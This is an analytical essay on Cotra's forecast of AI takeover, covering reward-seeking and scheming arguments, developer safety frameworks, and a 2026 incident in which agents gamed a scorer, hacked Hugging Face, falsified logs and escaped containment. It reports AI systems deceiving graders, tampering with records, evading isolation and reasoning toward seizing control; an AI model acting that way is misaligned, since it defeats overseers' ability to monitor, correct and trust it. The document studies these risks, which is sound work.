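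The run also had no safety training, an important difference from the baseline, where even a naive safety effort penalizes lying. Højmark and colleagues expect such training to be less effective on a model that already seeks reward, since it may teach the model only what graders want in particular settings. They list their reliance on a single run and short programming tasks as limitations. The pseudonymous researcher vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to reproduce the effect in Olmo 3, an open model with published snapshots from before and after its reinforcement learning, and did not find it. Either Olmo's training did not produce reward-seeking, or the model did not learn the documents' content well enough to reveal it. Højmark and colleagues had warned that a negative result on a new model would be ambiguous in this way.

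### From gaming to seizing control

Premise 7 starts from the point that evaluators can't give Alex the maximum reward all the time, because then nothing would push it to improve. If Alex controlled its own rewards, it could have the maximum permanently. Cotra therefore regards a takeover as a result of Alex generalizing well, since it would keep doing what it did in training, with better opportunities.

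One reader wondered why Alex would need to control humanity when controlling a datacenter, or Magma, would be much easier. Cotra answered that Alex would have to keep the datacenter, and people could cut its power or bomb it. AI systems that tried to leave human control would therefore effectively be at war with humanity until they were secure. She thought they might well leave Earth alone afterwards, and that the violence might be no worse than when technologically stronger human groups conquered weaker ones.

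The answer works if Alex wants its rewards to last. A model that cared only about its immediate score could falsify the record even if people would discover it later. Whether Alex would be short-sighted, as one reader expected, depends heavily on training details such as the discount factor γ. If γ is 0.999 per timestep, a reward 10,000 timesteps away counts for about 0.005% of its full value. If γ is 0.999999, it counts for 99%. Cotra imagines episodes that last for millions of timesteps and cover whole research projects, which would push toward long-range planning. Another reader pointed out that Magma could accidentally lengthen Alex's horizon by lowering past rewards when it discovers old misconduct, because the score for even a short task would then depend on who is in charge later.

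Another commenter offered a Go program as a counterexample. It could win by hacking the computer that runs the game, but a program that spent its time thinking about hacking would play worse Go, so training favors one that thinks only about the board. The example is less reassuring about Alex, whose tasks involve computers and people from the start.

Premise 8 has to cover nearly every other motive, including good ones. Cotra considers the possibility that Alex sincerely wants to help people. Even then, Alex would have had to deceive them during training whenever deception earned more reward, or training would have weakened the goal. By the end, a helpful goal and many unhelpful ones would have produced identical behavior, and there would be no reason, based on the rewards, to expect the helpful one. This argument depends heavily on the size of the gap in premise 5. If a helpful, always honest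 model earns 0.900 and a deceptive one earns 0.901, the difference is so small that training might well leave the honest model unchanged.

Moral scruples might also prevent a takeover. Few people are psychopaths, so perhaps few models would be. Cotra replies that people under the near-total control of a group with different values wouldn't need to be psychopaths to revolt, and that complete submission would look more like Stockholm syndrome. But this assumes that Alex has interests that human control frustrates. A model might instead keep its habits from the lab after deployment and go on asking permission. Cotra says in a footnote that a stronger argument for this could change her mind.

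Later work has widened the range of motives a model might have without settling which it would have. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* treats reward-seeking as one of several motives that training could favor, without singling it out, and considers it far from certain that any of them will arise. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* finds early forms of these motives in current systems, which routinely take shortcuts to score well, such as writing a test's expected answers directly into their code. It describes this misalignment as still somewhat incoherent and presents its account of how such motives could lead to humans losing power as speculative.

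Premise 9 depends most on the assumptions. If Magma caught Alex attempting a takeover, most people would expect Magma to switch Alex off. Under the assumptions about racing and safety effort, Magma penalizes Alex instead, and Cotra adds that a company without a large lead might hesitate to shut Alex down because a competitor could soon deploy something similar. Cotra expects the penalties to teach Alex patience, but an optimist could answer that early penalties might create a lasting aversion to takeover attempts. Children learn not to steal at an age when adults nearly always catch them, and most grow up to be honest even when nobody is looking. Cotra discusses this argument in an appendix and isn't persuaded.

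The critics have a point that takeover follows almost automatically from premises 4 to 8, because those premises exclude everyone who might have interfered.

### Carlsmith's lower figure

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher then at Open Philanthropy, assumed similar training methods but gave a much lower probability for a related outcome. In *Scheming AIs* (2023), he considered whether AI systems might perform well in training in order to gain power later, which he calls scheming. He put the probability at about 25% if developers use baseline machine learning methods to train AI systems that have goals and are sophisticated enough to scheme.

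Carlsmith's 25% estimate for scheming doesn't directly contradict Cotra's figure, because scheming is a motive, and a schemer might fail to take over or never get the chance. His definition also excludes a system that games its training only because it wants reward in the current episode, the kind premise 7 describes. His 25% is closer to a partial estimate for premise 8.

Much of Carlsmith's uncertainty is about whether scheming would be a good strategy. If it is, a very wide range of goals would lead a system to perform well in training, and training could easily produce one of them. But a schemer has to care about what happens after the episode ends, its goals have to survive the rest of its training, and its prospects of power have to be good enough to justify waiting. Carlsmith also points out that schemers must do extra reasoning, which could hurt their performance. In the example above,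 a performance loss of 0.001 per episode would cancel the whole advantage of gaming.

Someone can accept the assumptions about training methods and capabilities, study the rest of the problem at length, and still think this motive will probably be absent. Cotra may have the stronger argument, but she needs that argument because the assumptions alone don't establish that the motive will be present.

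### Whether the word "specific" makes the claim circular

Suppose a safety measure prevents takeover. A defender of the forecast could call it a specific countermeasure and point out that the claim only covered worlds without one. If defenders could do this with every measure that worked, nothing could count against the claim.

Cotra's definition of the baseline mostly keeps the assumptions from guaranteeing a takeover by themselves. The definition depends on which methods developers were already using, or could easily adapt, in 2022, not on whether those methods prevent takeover. If developers scaled up human feedback on diverse tasks (HFDT) using only those methods, and their models became able to defeat humanity but never tried, that would be evidence against Cotra's claim that the baseline likely leads to takeover.

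The exception is "advanced" debate and amplification, which Cotra excludes from the baseline and defines by their success in preventing deception. If a simple form of debate prevented deception, it would count as advanced, so the result would not refute the forecast even though it should.

A tool's purpose can also make it hard to classify. A company might adopt a tool for reading a model's internal computation to help engineers find bugs, and the tool might also expose a planned takeover. The tool isn't a baseline technique, but the company didn't adopt it to prevent a takeover either. A reader can avoid both problems by settling the list of baseline techniques before looking at the results. The forecast is then about the methods in use in July 2022, and it is wrong if those methods would probably have been enough to prevent a takeover.

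### Whether any experiment could count against it

Other readers complained that no experiment could test the claim. One saw this as the real divide between AI safety and the rest of machine learning, saying that machine learning relies on experimental results, while safety researchers deny that they can learn much from experiments until it is too late.

Cotra had given some grounds for the complaint. In the appendix on what would change her mind, she imagined aliens who learn that a human spaceship will land on their planet in ten years. They want to know whether the humans will conquer them, but they can experiment only on mice. She thought they might do better to reason from what they already believed than to study the mice. She had more hope for experiments on small AI models, but took the comparison more seriously than most machine learning researchers seemed to.

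In the comments she clarified that she was not ruling experiments out, but had trouble thinking of realistic ones that would both change her mind and seem fair to people who disagreed with her. As she saw it, anyone who expects a powerful model not to play the training game is claiming to know a particular way gradient descent falls short of the best strategy. So she would want to see researchers correctly predict such shortfalls many times, in different domains. Optimists had no reason to accept that test, since they didn't see their position as a theory of how gradient descent fails.

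Her main reason for expecting so little from experiments was that models couldn't yet play the training game. That reason no longer fully holds, because by 2026 some models were reasoning explicitly about their graders. The design that Højmark and colleagues used also avoids a problem that had worried her, that a model can pass its tests either by being safe or by gaming them. If the influence of beliefs about the grader had stayed flat during o3's training, that would have been evidence against premise 6. The attempt with Olmo 3 provides a small amount of such evidence.

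Premises 7 to 9 are harder to test. Developers can't safely give a model a real opportunity to overthrow humanity, and Cotra doubted that they could fake one convincingly. A capable model could wait for an event that would be too expensive to stage in a test, such as somebody factoring an extremely large number, an example she credits to the researcher Paul Christiano.

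## Whether developers' safety work is as basic as assumed

The assumption of a naive safety effort is easier to test than a claim about a future model's goals, because readers can compare it with what AI companies have done since 2022. These companies publish their policies, let outsiders test their models and sometimes have accidents in public.

The assumption, as Cotra worded it, already allows for a lot of safety work, so a developer's large safety team or sincere mission statement is no evidence against it.

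### What would count against it

A measure counts against the assumption if a developer adopted it to keep AI systems from escaping human control, uses it on its strongest models, and lets the results affect whether it trains or releases them.

The requirement about control excludes work on prejudiced speech and most work on misuse. For example, a filter that stops a customer from getting help with a bioweapon protects against the customer rather than the model. The requirement about strong models excludes methods that a company has tried only on small ones. A company's strongest model is often unreleased, so what the company does during training and internal use matters as much as its checks before a launch. A test can't change a decision if nobody has to act on the result.

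A developer's safety work can be more than a naive effort even if it fails, as with an elaborate but poorly executed alarm.

### What OpenAI planned in 2022

In *Our approach to alignment research* (2022), published the month after Cotra's post, Jan Leike, John Schulman and Jeffrey Wu set out OpenAI's plans for alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue what people intend. OpenAI planned to train models on human feedback, train models to help people evaluate other models, and eventually train models to do alignment research.

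Human feedback was already OpenAI's main technique for aligning its deployed language models. People preferred answers from InstructGPT, which was trained this way, to those from an ordinary language model 100 times larger. This training took about 20,000 hours of human feedback and less than 2% of the computing power used for GPT-3's initial training. That is little enough that a company would do it just to improve its product, so a reader can't infer anything from it about the company's attitude to AI takeover.

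But OpenAI did not expect human feedback to be enough for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work. It thought, much as Cotra did, that as tasks become harder to judge, models might learn to tell their evaluators what they want to hear. It therefore planned to have models help with evaluation. In one experiment, a model wrote criticisms of its own summaries, and people who had these criticisms found 50% more flaws on average. OpenAI wanted to try debate and iterated amplification next, whose advanced forms Cotra had left out of the baseline.

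OpenAI also hoped to hand over almost all the intellectual labor of alignment research to AI systems. It admitted that the least capable models able to help might already be too dangerous if they were not properly aligned. According to Wilbin's summary of an interview with Cotra, essentially every frontier AI company now gives this as its safety plan for superintelligence. Once AI starts to automate AI research, each plans to move much of its AI labor from speeding up progress to protective work.

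OpenAI was clearly thinking about more than day-to-day behavior, since it wrote that unaligned AGI could pose substantial risks to humanity. But it said it was underinvesting in robustness and interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a model), and it named no test result that would delay a training run or release. Only the planned research that had not yet reached OpenAI's products went beyond a naive effort.

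Cotra knew that such research was under way, some of it at AI companies, but didn't treat it as refuting the assumption. She worried that companies would deploy very powerful models while the safer training methods were still less developed than the ordinary ones.

### Frameworks that can hold up a release

In September 2023 Anthropic published the first safety framework, a policy in which a developer states in advance which capabilities would make a model dangerous and what it will do if a model has them. Other developers followed. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, compared these policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Developers commonly commit to halting development if a worrying capability appears before they can put the right protections in place. They also specify when they will run their tests, which may be during training as well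 as before and after release.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two thresholds. If a model reaches the "High" level of a dangerous capability, OpenAI must sufficiently reduce the associated risks before deploying it. If a model reaches "Critical", OpenAI must also have safeguards in place during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees their decisions.

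On paper, this meets the requirement about decisions, which nothing in the 2022 plan did. It is less clear whether it is about takeover, because the thresholds measure what a model can do, whoever is directing it. Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach Critical, in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explained in September 2026 that the model could, with the right tools and access, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. A criminal with access to Astra could misuse this ability, but a model with this ability could also use it against its own developer. OpenAI's discussion of safeguards covered alignment and monitoring as well as abuse by users.

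Developers have also added tests that bear more directly on takeover. By mid-2026 Anthropic was testing its strongest models for the ability to scheme, and Google DeepMind had extended its framework to cover misalignment and the use of models inside the company. In May 2026 OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to show how its practices line up with new requirements in California and the European Union. Its risk assessments cover released models and, in some cases, models used only inside the company, where the risk is that a model gets around human oversight. It would have been unusual for a company to make such assessments in 2022.

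### How nine developers compare

OpenAI publishes a lot about its safety work, but it is only one developer. Seven outside experts graded nine developers on 37 indicators for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), using evidence up to June 3, 2026. The "existential safety" grade is the most relevant to Cotra's forecast. It covers a company's strategy for extreme risks, its internal monitoring and control of models, its technical safety research and its support for such research elsewhere.

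| Developer | Overall | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C+ | C | D |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | C- | F |
| Z.ai | D- | F | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | F | D- | F |
| xAI | F | D- | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | F | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F | F | F |

Existential safety was every developer's worst area, or tied for worst. The reviewers acknowledged some constructive attempts, including Google DeepMind's commitments on monitoring and Meta's provisions on loss of control, but called them "entirely inadequate." They also argued that "detection is not prevention" and so questioned the industry's reliance on interpretability and on reading models' written reasoning.

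Their comments on the frameworks concern the link between tests and decisions. OpenAI's leaders can override the Safety Advisory Group. It was unclear which internal body at Google DeepMind could halt a deployment independently of the executives. xAI had thresholds but no procedure connecting them to deployment decisions, so crossing one did not require any action. The Future of Life Institute recommended that four of the nine companies (Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral) publish a full framework. Several leading companies had also weakened their promises to pause.

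The institute campaigns on AI risk, and its preferences affect some indicators. Companies get credit for answering its survey and for endorsing a 2025 statement on superintelligence. But those indicators count toward the grade for sharing information, which is not in the table. The grades are expert opinions about the quality of each company's work, so a D+ doesn't mean a company has made only a naive effort. For the lowest-graded developers, though, the index found hardly any work aimed at preventing takeover. The assumption may give some of them too much credit, because Cotra's Magma at least tries hard to make its model behave well day to day.

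### The Hugging Face incident

The behavior of OpenAI's agents a month after the index's cutoff date was a harder test of whether developers' safety work is as basic as assumed. The company was evaluating how well its models could hack, as safety frameworks call for. On July 8 it began experiments with tens of thousands of agents running on several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model. It had meant to isolate the agents from one another.

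Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the incident for METR and Redwood Research, and reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 of the agents had found a way to exchange messages. In less than a week, the agents sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and gained access to its servers.

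The trouble started when OpenAI unintentionally gave agents impossible tasks and they began looking for ways to cheat. They soon worked out how to produce the right answers, but they wrongly believed the automated scorer would check how they had obtained them, so they looked for a way to fool it. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, and less to steal answers, which they could already produce.

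Wijk and colleagues found that agents recognized the attack as out of bounds and unethical, but more than 90% of those active on the message board during the attack joined in anyway. Many also wanted to tamper with the records of their own actions. In about 7% of the records the investigators evaluated, an agent had falsified at least one place so that it appeared to run one command while running another. The tampering consisted of small experiments meant to deceive the scorer, but people investigating an incident depend on the same records.

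Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group, which fits less well with the story of Alex. An agent that cared only about its own reward would have had little reason to take that risk.

The assumption about safety effort depends on what safeguards the agents faced. OpenAI relied mainly on isolation, which failed. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), the company did not know that its agents were hacking Hugging Face. It had already had a warning when the internal service that agents used to pass messages became unstable and went down on July 4. OpenAI opened a security response the next day, almost a week before the attack.

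In this respect, OpenAI did worse than Magma. Cotra's story assumes that Alex stays confined until Magma chooses to deploy it. A reader commenting on Cotra's essay about the incident asked why OpenAI hadn't run its tests on a machine with no internet connection.

In that essay, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), Cotra felt that the incident was more than halfway from the cheating researchers knew of six months before to a full AI takeover. Her examples of that earlier cheating were single agents that edited a test or opened a file of answers. She thought that within another six months frontier agents would probably be able to keep a hidden deployment of themselves running inside an AI company, and that a takeover could plausibly grow from there. "Halfway" is an impression with no defined scale, but she had spent days reading the agents' reasoning, and five of her earlier beliefs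 about the incident turned out to be badly wrong.

The investigation had limits. The three investigators, who took no payment, spent a total of six days at OpenAI, focused on the week of July 7 to 13, and did not examine the company's planned fixes. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, though they wrote that, apart from the removals they noted, it removed nothing important to their conclusions.

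*AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) noted that agents at Anthropic, like those at OpenAI, had escaped supposedly secure internal environments and hacked into companies. METR had documented 44 incidents at major developers in which agents acted against their users' intentions, escaped from test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR wants outside experts to investigate the worst of these with enough access to run the models and study their training data. Without such investigations, a developer may fix the vulnerability an agent exploited without learning why the agent was looking for one.

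### What OpenAI changed afterwards

OpenAI's response went well beyond the penalties that Magma relies on. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* described new safeguards, including tighter security for its research systems and more monitoring of models' written reasoning. Concern about models escaping control also led OpenAI to hold back its largest planned run of reinforcement learning while it strengthened these safeguards, as eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported.

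In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed making this more systematic by requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, the documentation would amount to a safety case, an organized argument from evidence that the risk is acceptable, as used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and said its framework for them was still in progress.

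OpenAI gave the fullest account of its practices on November 18 in *Managing frontier AI risk*. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, describes it in detail. OpenAI divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and the model must pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage. If the evidence is insufficient, OpenAI can stop training or withhold a release.

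During research, OpenAI relies mainly on containment and monitoring because, it says, the science does not yet allow it to count on alignment alone to prevent harm. It now trains frontier models without an internet connection, behind three layers of isolation, and has teams of its own strongest models try to break out. It monitors everything these models do. A central control can stop their output within 35 seconds of an order. This control acts on the underlying infrastructure, so it works even if a researcher forgot to build a stop function into a particular program.

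In September, an agent in training found a gap in the network settings and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began investigating three minutes later. Stopping the job took about two and a half hours. 日本時事新聞 reported that OpenAI then suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1 and added two independent layers of blocking.

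According to OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), the company's monitoring also includes probes that read a model's internal activity. In November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would evaluate its models' alignment and its safeguards from inside the company.

By its own account, OpenAI meets all three requirements. It adopted these measures to keep models under control, it applies them to unreleased models, and they have already stopped training runs. Whether the measures affect decisions still depends on the people in charge. The Safety Advisory Group may check decisions at each stage and a board committee supervises, but this is close to the arrangement the index's reviewers criticized.

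### Why "naive" needs a date

Cotra's baseline consists of measures that were in common use, or nearly so, in July 2022. Leading developers now routinely use practices that were rare or did not exist then. The largest Western companies now commonly set capability thresholds and test for scheming. Monitoring a model's written reasoning would have made little sense in 2022, when most models did not write out long chains of reasoning before acting.

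This can mislead anyone who applies the forecast to a later year. Suppose a critic in 2026 says that developers still do only the basic things, and concludes that takeover is more likely than not. If "basic" means whatever most leading companies currently do, it now includes round-the-clock monitoring and network isolation. Cotra never argued that takeover is likely despite those measures, so the critic is making a much stronger claim than hers without giving any argument for it. The critic could also repeat the claim indefinitely, because any measure that most leading companies adopt would then count as basic.

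If "naive" keeps its 2022 meaning, the forecast stays the same but applies to fewer and fewer developers. Keeping that meaning is the better choice because the assumption can then be refuted. It also means that anyone who thinks takeover is likely under 2026 practices has to make a new argument for it.

How widely a safety measure is used does not affect how well it works. Models have also changed along with the precautions. OpenAI concluded from the July incident that isolation alone could not contain a highly capable model, although isolation was an ordinary part of Cotra's scenario. A company can do far more safety work than it did in 2022 and still have less control over its models if their ability to get around controls has grown faster.

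### Two readings of the record

A reader could conclude that Cotra's forecast rests on an assumption that no longer holds for the leading developers, even if it still holds for DeepSeek and Mistral. By the end of 2026, the company whose 2022 research plan contained nothing to stop a release had stopped training runs because models had escaped, built a switch to halt them, and invited in outside assessors. Penalties for bad behavior are only a small part of this work, so much of it counts as specific countermeasures under Cotra's own distinction.

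A more skeptical reader would point out that most of the additions are further ways of watching behavior. Tests for scheming show how a model acts in a given situation, and monitors check what it does and writes. Observing more situations is still behavioral safety, done more thoroughly, and more tests would do little against a model that can tell when it is probably being tested, as Cotra expected of Alex. The probes are a partial exception because they examine the model's internals, but OpenAI uses them to catch bad behavior, while Cotra had in mind feedback that shapes the model's thinking during training.

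The first reading is right about the assumption as Cotra worded it, at least for OpenAI. Cotra's argument requires developers to respond to misbehavior only with penalties and more training, but OpenAI now also contains, stops and investigates it. The skeptic is right about a narrower point: the argument also requires developers to judge a model by its behavior, and that still describes all of them fairly well.

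Containment is the clearest break with the baseline because it limits what a model can do regardless of its goals. But it is strongest in the lab, the stage where Cotra saw the least danger. When OpenAI moves a model into internal use, the model gains access to the internet and to the company's Slack messages, source code and internal infrastructure. OpenAI regards this step as a large change in risk. The company then depends less on isolation and more on monitoring, filters and the model's alignment, which it tests before the move, mostly by examining the model's behavior.

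## Whether developers race as assumed

Cotra's racing assumption is about where developers stop and has little to do with how fast they go. The forecast may therefore still apply to OpenAI and Anthropic, even though their delays in 2026 hardly seem like racing. OpenAI stopped some work on its strongest models in August and again in September, and Anthropic put off training its next one in November.

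### What the assumption excludes

The assumption is that AI companies will reach models that could defeat humanity without "pausing" first. Cotra put that word in quotation marks, and her description of Magma shows that she meant "not stopping at some sub-dangerous level of capability", so a short break wouldn't violate the assumption. Magma doesn't stop at a model that imitates people fairly well or one that excels in a narrow field. It keeps improving its models until they are, at least collectively, far more capable than humans.

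A pause counts against the racing assumption only if it keeps the developer below the dangerous level. Suppose Magma would have finished training Alex on June 1. A two-week halt in the spring would move the date to June 15 and change nothing else, so the same evaluators would make the same mistakes. A short pause could still help if researchers used the time to finish a safer way of training Alex, but then the assumption about safety effort would have failed, not the racing assumption.

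The assumption is also easier to satisfy than it sounds, because Cotra wrote about AI companies in general, but her scenario requires only one company to act as Magma does. If ten developers can train such a model and nine stop, the tenth can still produce Alex.

### Why Cotra suspected that developers would race

Many safety researchers in 2022 hoped or planned for developers to advance until they reached a dangerous zone, then pause and become more careful. Cotra was substantially less optimistic. She expected that if enormously powerful AI could be built, someone, perhaps an authoritarian government, would race to build it, and everyone else would feel at least some pressure to get there first.

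Careful developers can also feel pressure to race. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), a post about Anthropic's delay, imagined a developer who sees an 80% chance of a good outcome if it builds advanced AI quickly itself, and a 60% chance if somebody else does. That developer would see stopping alone as the worse choice. But every company can make the same calculation with itself as the careful one, and they can't all be right.

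Racing by some developers can also make the assumption of a naive safety effort true in effect, even if most developers do much more. Suppose a careful developer is three months ahead of a careless rival, and its precautions slow it down by 20%. The rival gains a fifth of a month every month and catches up after 15 months. If the first model able to defeat humanity arrives later than that, it will probably come from the rival, and the careful developer's precautions will not restrain it. The careful developer may also foresee this and drop its precautions to stay ahead. The two assumptions therefore tend to be true or false together, and anyone who assigns probabilities to them has to account for this correlation.

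In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI, which ranked highest on the Future of Life Institute's safety index, were still ahead of the Chinese developers ranked near the bottom. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says American companies rarely lead Chinese ones by more than 6 to 12 months. If caution slowed a developer by 20%, a lead of that size would last two and a half to five years. But the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so the competitive pressure among them is much greater.

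Amodei thinks competition can also spread caution. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei's example from hiring. When candidates join Anthropic because of one of its responsible practices, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that after a few have done so, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice. Mowshowitz likes the mechanism but points out that it only works if Anthropic stays near the front, which encourages others to race as well. He also considers Anthropic's own safety standard woefully inadequate, and if he is right, companies that matched it would still not be safe enough.

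### Grace's case that slowing down is possible

In December 2022, five months after Cotra's post, Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts disputed the idea that nobody can slow AI down. In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace 2022), she complained that people worried about extinction would spend a decade and a half trying to design a perfectly good superintelligence, give up because it was too hard, and then dismiss a slowdown as unrealistic because it meant coordinating a lot of people. She had no firm view on whether anyone should try to slow AI research, but thought the first guess should be "probably".

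Her evidence is that people hold back valuable technologies all the time. The US Food and Drug Administration banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the disease was killing about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Early researchers on recombinant DNA organized a moratorium on their own work, followed by guidelines prohibiting certain experiments. Countries have barely pursued human cloning or the genetic modification of people, even though either might make them more competitive and they have no explicit agreement against it. Economic incentives can be surprisingly weak even when nobody objects to a technology. Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mold affected bacteria, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939.

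Grace also thinks people picture coordination too narrowly, as a treaty that every country has to sign against its own interests. Nearly everyone refrains from eating sand without a treaty, because they know it does them no good. If AI that escapes control would ruin whoever builds it, building it is a similar mistake, and developers who understood this would need no other reason to stop. Grace is closer to Cotra on this point than she first appears. Cotra was worried precisely because many researchers and executives didn't believe the danger was high.

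Some of these examples fit AI better than others. A researcher in China edited the genes of babies and went to prison for it. That one failure of restraint did limited harm, but if a model could defeat humanity, one failure might be enough for it to do so. Penicillin was neglected for a decade because few people were trying to develop it, whereas Anthropic raised $81 billion when it went public in November 2026. The examples refute the claim that a profitable technology always arrives as fast as it can, but they are weaker evidence that every developer will stop at the same point.

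Grace also suspects that people who think about AI risk treat any force above zero as overwhelming, and so see a temporary delay as worthless. This applies to the forecast because Cotra's assumption considers only whether developers stop before the dangerous level. A five-year delay would therefore count as racing, although it could give researchers time for a great deal of safety work.

### Whether fear of lawsuits would slow deployment

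One reader of Cotra's post found the argument compelling but thought a more optimistic machine learning researcher would object to how Magma deploys Alex. The reader wrote that large technology companies were already terrified of releasing open-ended AI models that act in the real world, because of liability and bad publicity. The reader found it hard to imagine one of them putting hundreds of thousands of copies to work and letting them run ahead of human science.

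The fear was reasonable in 2022, but it has not kept companies from selling very capable models on a very large scale. By the second quarter of 2026, OpenAI's revenue was $6.7 billion and Anthropic's was more than $11.5 billion. Deployment also doesn't have to involve customers. Magma's copies of Alex could do much of their research inside the company, where they would harm few outsiders who could sue. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking part in an internal test.

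The threat of a lawsuit also gives a company good reason to prevent harms such as false medical advice or deleted files, but Cotra already assumes that Magma will achieve this day-to-day safety. After a successful takeover there might be no court left to award damages, so the threat does least to deter the largest potential losses. It may still help by making companies respond to smaller incidents that are warning signs of larger ones. Amodei wants to keep existing liability law but thinks it can't ensure safety without regulation, and Mowshowitz agrees that the incentives are misaligned.

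### OpenAI's pauses in August and September

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that describes every company and country as under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing AI development. The statement supports Cotra's account of why developers might race, but it also shows that many of their employees would like an alternative to racing.

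OpenAI slowed down the next month. *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (Constantin, 2026) reported that on August 7 the company announced it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, its next model, and would pause some work on it. On August 18 OpenAI disclosed a wider halt. It had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its newest models intended for deployment, according to the Chinese news report *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (刘, 2026). Some of the work had resumed by then, but the largest run was still on hold while researchers studied the models' behavior in smaller runs.

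Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, added that the company still expected to release new models soon and that the delay would affect later ones. Two weeks after the announcement, OpenAI was preparing to release Astra despite its Critical rating. The company slowed down but then continued toward greater capability, which is compatible with racing as Cotra defines it.

The pause had drawbacks for OpenAI. OpenAI estimated that the new monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitored. Investors were already disappointed that the company's revenue was growing more slowly than Anthropic's, 刘 reported, and its operating loss had reached $12.3 billion in the second quarter. Meanwhile, Meta pressed ahead. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* (2026) reported Mark Zuckerberg's argument that the real danger was the concentration of AI in a few companies.

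By September, it had become acceptable for AI laboratories to discuss slowing down. According to *OpenAI Scientist Urges Safety Limits on AI Research* (Abdullahi, 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, thought that companies might need to slow development as AI automated more research and became harder to monitor. Amodei published an essay calling for a slower pace across the industry. In the Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026), experts assessed commitments by the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies.

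OpenAI paused a second time, from September 20 to October 1, after an agent escaped onto the public internet. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reported that this pause, broader than the first, covered training, evaluation, and nearly any use of the most capable models that involved tools. Before restarting, OpenAI required confirmation that it had closed the gap and further attempts by testers to break the system.

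These conditions concerned a fault in OpenAI's network. They did not require progress on the models' goals or limit how capable the next model could be. Both pauses also followed alarming discoveries, and a company that pauses to fix a problem may still be willing to move faster afterwards.

### Anthropic's delay

Anthropic's November decision to delay training was different because, by Amodei's account, nothing had gone wrong. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) announced that the company had moved the initial training of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve its security and the model's alignment. He promised to extend the delay if progress on safety was unsatisfactory, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). The company's shares rose 15.9% that day, which suggests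 that investors did not mind, though one day's trading is weak evidence about competitive pressure.

Amodei called a six-week delay very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic's lead were three months, such a delay could use up half of it. But the delay may postpone dangerous capabilities only slightly, because the company's research continues in the meantime. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates a median postponement of 2 to 3 days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, adds that the group's model probably underestimates the effect a little.

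So a delay can be expensive for a company and still give the world very little extra time. The six weeks are some evidence that Anthropic is willing to make sacrifices, but the 2 to 3 days matter more for the racing assumption.

Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it to improve later ones. Amodei suggested that legislation should require 60 to 90 days at first. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate the effect on the arrival of superintelligence, and Lifland gives figures for two earlier milestones:

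| Waiting period for each new model | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | about 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days (for a 60-day wait) |

The delays exceed the waiting periods in several cases because the wait applies to every new generation of models. They are still modest because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Both sets of estimates come from the same forecasting model, so their agreement doesn't independently confirm it. Lifland describes the uncertainty as high.

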